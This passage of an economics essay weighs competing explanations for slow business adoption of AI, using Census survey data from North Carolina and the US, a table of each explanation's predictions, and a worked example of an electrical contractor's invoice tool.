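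*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes another participant, a field-services company that rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collectors as a sequence of AI modules. Those jobs include much of what the contractor's office manager does. A supplier that packaged such a system would spare its customers both the programming and the search for uses, because an electrician can tell from the name what an "invoice checker for electricians" is for.

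### Law, data protection and trust

According to a 2025 Fortune article on India, many companies mistakenly treat AI adoption as a tooling problem. Executives want to know whether they can use AI consistently without shifting the risk onto individual employees. In many stalled projects, nobody has decided who is responsible for mistakes, and users must judge for themselves when to rely on the system.

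Redbox, the British government's secure assistant, shows how much permission can matter. Officials would not have pasted sensitive papers into a public website even if the models had been better. But a product solved this trust problem, so Redbox also supports the explanation that employers lack tools.

Law can also cause a shortage of tools. A supplier that might have to pay for a wrong diagnosis has good reason not to sell a diagnostic tool, and rules on medical data can stop it from getting the records it needs to build one. A hospital may then appear to lack only a product, although the underlying obstacle is the law.

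In the 2021 American survey that McElheran and colleagues used, only about 1% of plant managers named uncertainty about regulations or industry standards as a barrier. Factories handle less personal data than hospitals or banks, and most laws on AI came after the survey, so the figure would probably be higher in those industries today.

### "Not applicable"

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau also asked businesses why they weren't using AI. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the answers from that state, where AI use closely matches the national average. The table lists these answers beside the barriers that managers of manufacturing plants reported in 2021. Businesses in North Carolina could give more than one reason.

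| Reason | North Carolina businesses not planning to use AI | US manufacturing plants, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable, or hard to find a use | 63% | 28% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% | – |
| Privacy or security | 22% | – |
| Cost | 7% | 43% |
| Lack of skilled workers or AI expertise | 6% | 12% |
| Employees' attitudes | – | 9% |
| Regulation or standards | – | 1% |

The surveys differ sharply on cost, though they asked different firms different questions. In 2021, AI in a factory usually meant a project with cameras, sensors and engineers. Today a business can start with a free chatbot. An owner who thinks of AI as a chatbot has no reason to complain about the price of a custom system, so the 7% figure doesn't show that the last mile has become cheap.

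The most common answer, "not applicable", is the hardest to interpret. According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 56.4% of the state's businesses had no plans to use AI in the next six months. If 63% of those gave this answer, they make up about 36 of every 100 businesses, nearly twice the 19 that used AI.

Nearly every employer writes emails and pays bills, so the answer can't be literally true for most of them. Small changes in a question's wording also affect what businesses think applies to them. Ramp quotes the Census Bureau's finding that some respondents skipped its older question on AI because they didn't see themselves as producers of goods or services.

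"Not applicable" may instead mean "not worth the trouble", which can be sensible. The contractor's office manager would save 0.8 minutes per invoice with a chatbot. For a firm with 30 invoices a month, that comes to 24 minutes a month. Even a perfect invoice tool would save it only two hours, so a shortage of tools is not this firm's main obstacle.

For other firms, the answer depends on what is on sale. Before VisiCalc, many small businesses could truthfully have said that a personal computer didn't apply to them. The reasons Smith reports don't include the lack of a suitable product, so an owner with that complaint might well choose "not applicable". If a third of the 36 firms meant this and then bought a good tool, the number of users would rise by about 60%. If only one in 20 did, it would rise by less than a tenth. The Census Bureau could find out which share is closer by describing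 a particular tool and its price, then asking whether the business would try it.

### What each explanation predicts

Most supporters of one explanation accept some part of the others. Taken alone, however, the explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Small firms against large ones | Many firms get the same packaged tool | Models improve but products don't |
|---|---|---|---|
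| Shortage of tools | Small firms lag because they can't build their own | Most gain fairly soon | Firms that can build pull ahead |
| Models lack abilities | Little difference, as all use the same models | Gains are small everywhere | Use and output rise in firms of every size |
| Firms must reorganise | Old firms struggle more than young ones | Results vary widely, and many firms lose at first | Little happens until firms change how they work |
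| Mistakes are dangerous | The task matters more than size | Use spreads fast only where errors are cheap | Dangerous work waits for long testing |
| Firms don't know where to use AI | Firms with few specialists or contacts lag | Firms that also get examples gain more | Firms do the same few things better |
| Law, data protection and trust | Depends on how sensitive the data are | Some firms wait until somebody accepts the risk | Little changes |
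| No need | Depends on the trade | The tool sits unused | Little changes |

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, but less than twice as likely, and industry matters more than size. Changes over time are better evidence. AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 in firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly in smaller ones, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Models improved greatly in those months, and any firm could subscribe to them, which fits a shortage of tools better than a lack of ability in the models. Among firms with one to four employees, the share using AI then rose from under 20% in early May to an average of 23.3% in the surveys up to early October. Better models and the first packages for small businesses both arrived in that period, so we can't tell which mattered more.

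Evidence from large firms doesn't fit Acemoglu's argument well. These firms can pay engineers to build what they can't buy, so if a shortage of tools were the main obstacle, they should already be showing clear gains. Yet most respondents to McKinsey's survey, which leans towards large organisations, reported no effect on earnings. A likely reason is that they haven't reorganised enough. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that businesses perform better commercially when they use AI more broadly and invest more in adapting their operations to it. Successful firms may have more to invest, but the North Carolina data show that most AI users haven't made any such changes.

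**The same tool in many firms.** In Dillon and colleagues' Copilot trial, employers strongly influenced which workers used the tool, and Danish workers used chatbots far more when their managers encouraged it. Both results support the explanations based on how firms are organised and whether they know where to use AI. But Copilot and chatbots are general assistants, and customers have to work out what to use them for. The customer-support assistant was already fitted to the company's work, and agents got more done with it even though their jobs stayed the same. That study covered only one company, so it can't show how much results would vary between firms. Nobody seems to have given a specialised AI tool to a large random group of firms.

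The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026. The share of American businesses using AI rose by about two-fifths between early November 2025 and early October 2026. If general ability were the main constraint, one would expect business use to have grown more, though the Census figure misses firms that already used AI and now use it more. Patel could also reply that each project on the index comes with a full brief, so the index barely tests learning on the job, which is the ability he thinks is missing.

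### How a good tool removes other obstacles

Some tools require little reorganisation. A doctor with an AI scribe talks to the patient as before and corrects a note instead of writing one. Hearing-impaired couriers in China got their chatbot inside the app they already used. In such cases the supplier has done much of the work that accounts for the customer's early loss in the J-curve.

Setting up the invoice checker would take the contractor 360 hours, nearly two years' worth of time savings at 192 hours a year. Suppose a supplier's software could propose the rules from past invoices and emails, cutting setup to 60 hours. The contractor would then recover that time in less than four months. A researcher who studied only the first case would conclude that reorganisation was the obstacle, because it takes a comparison with the second to see that the first tool was poor.

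The more of a job a tool takes over, the more the firm has to decide about the rest of that job, however well the supplier has built the tool. For example, a firm that uses software to price work without an estimator has to decide who will now talk to customers, approve discounts and take the blame for a bad quote.

The effects of the obstacles also multiply. Suppose a firm adopts AI only if it can buy a suitable tool, knows where to use it, trusts the supplier with its data and is willing to change how people work. If each condition holds for 70% of firms, independently of the others, only 24% adopt. Removing any one obstacle raises that to 34%, so in this example no single obstacle is the main one. But if a suitable tool also makes it obvious where to use AI, it removes two obstacles and the share reaches 49%.
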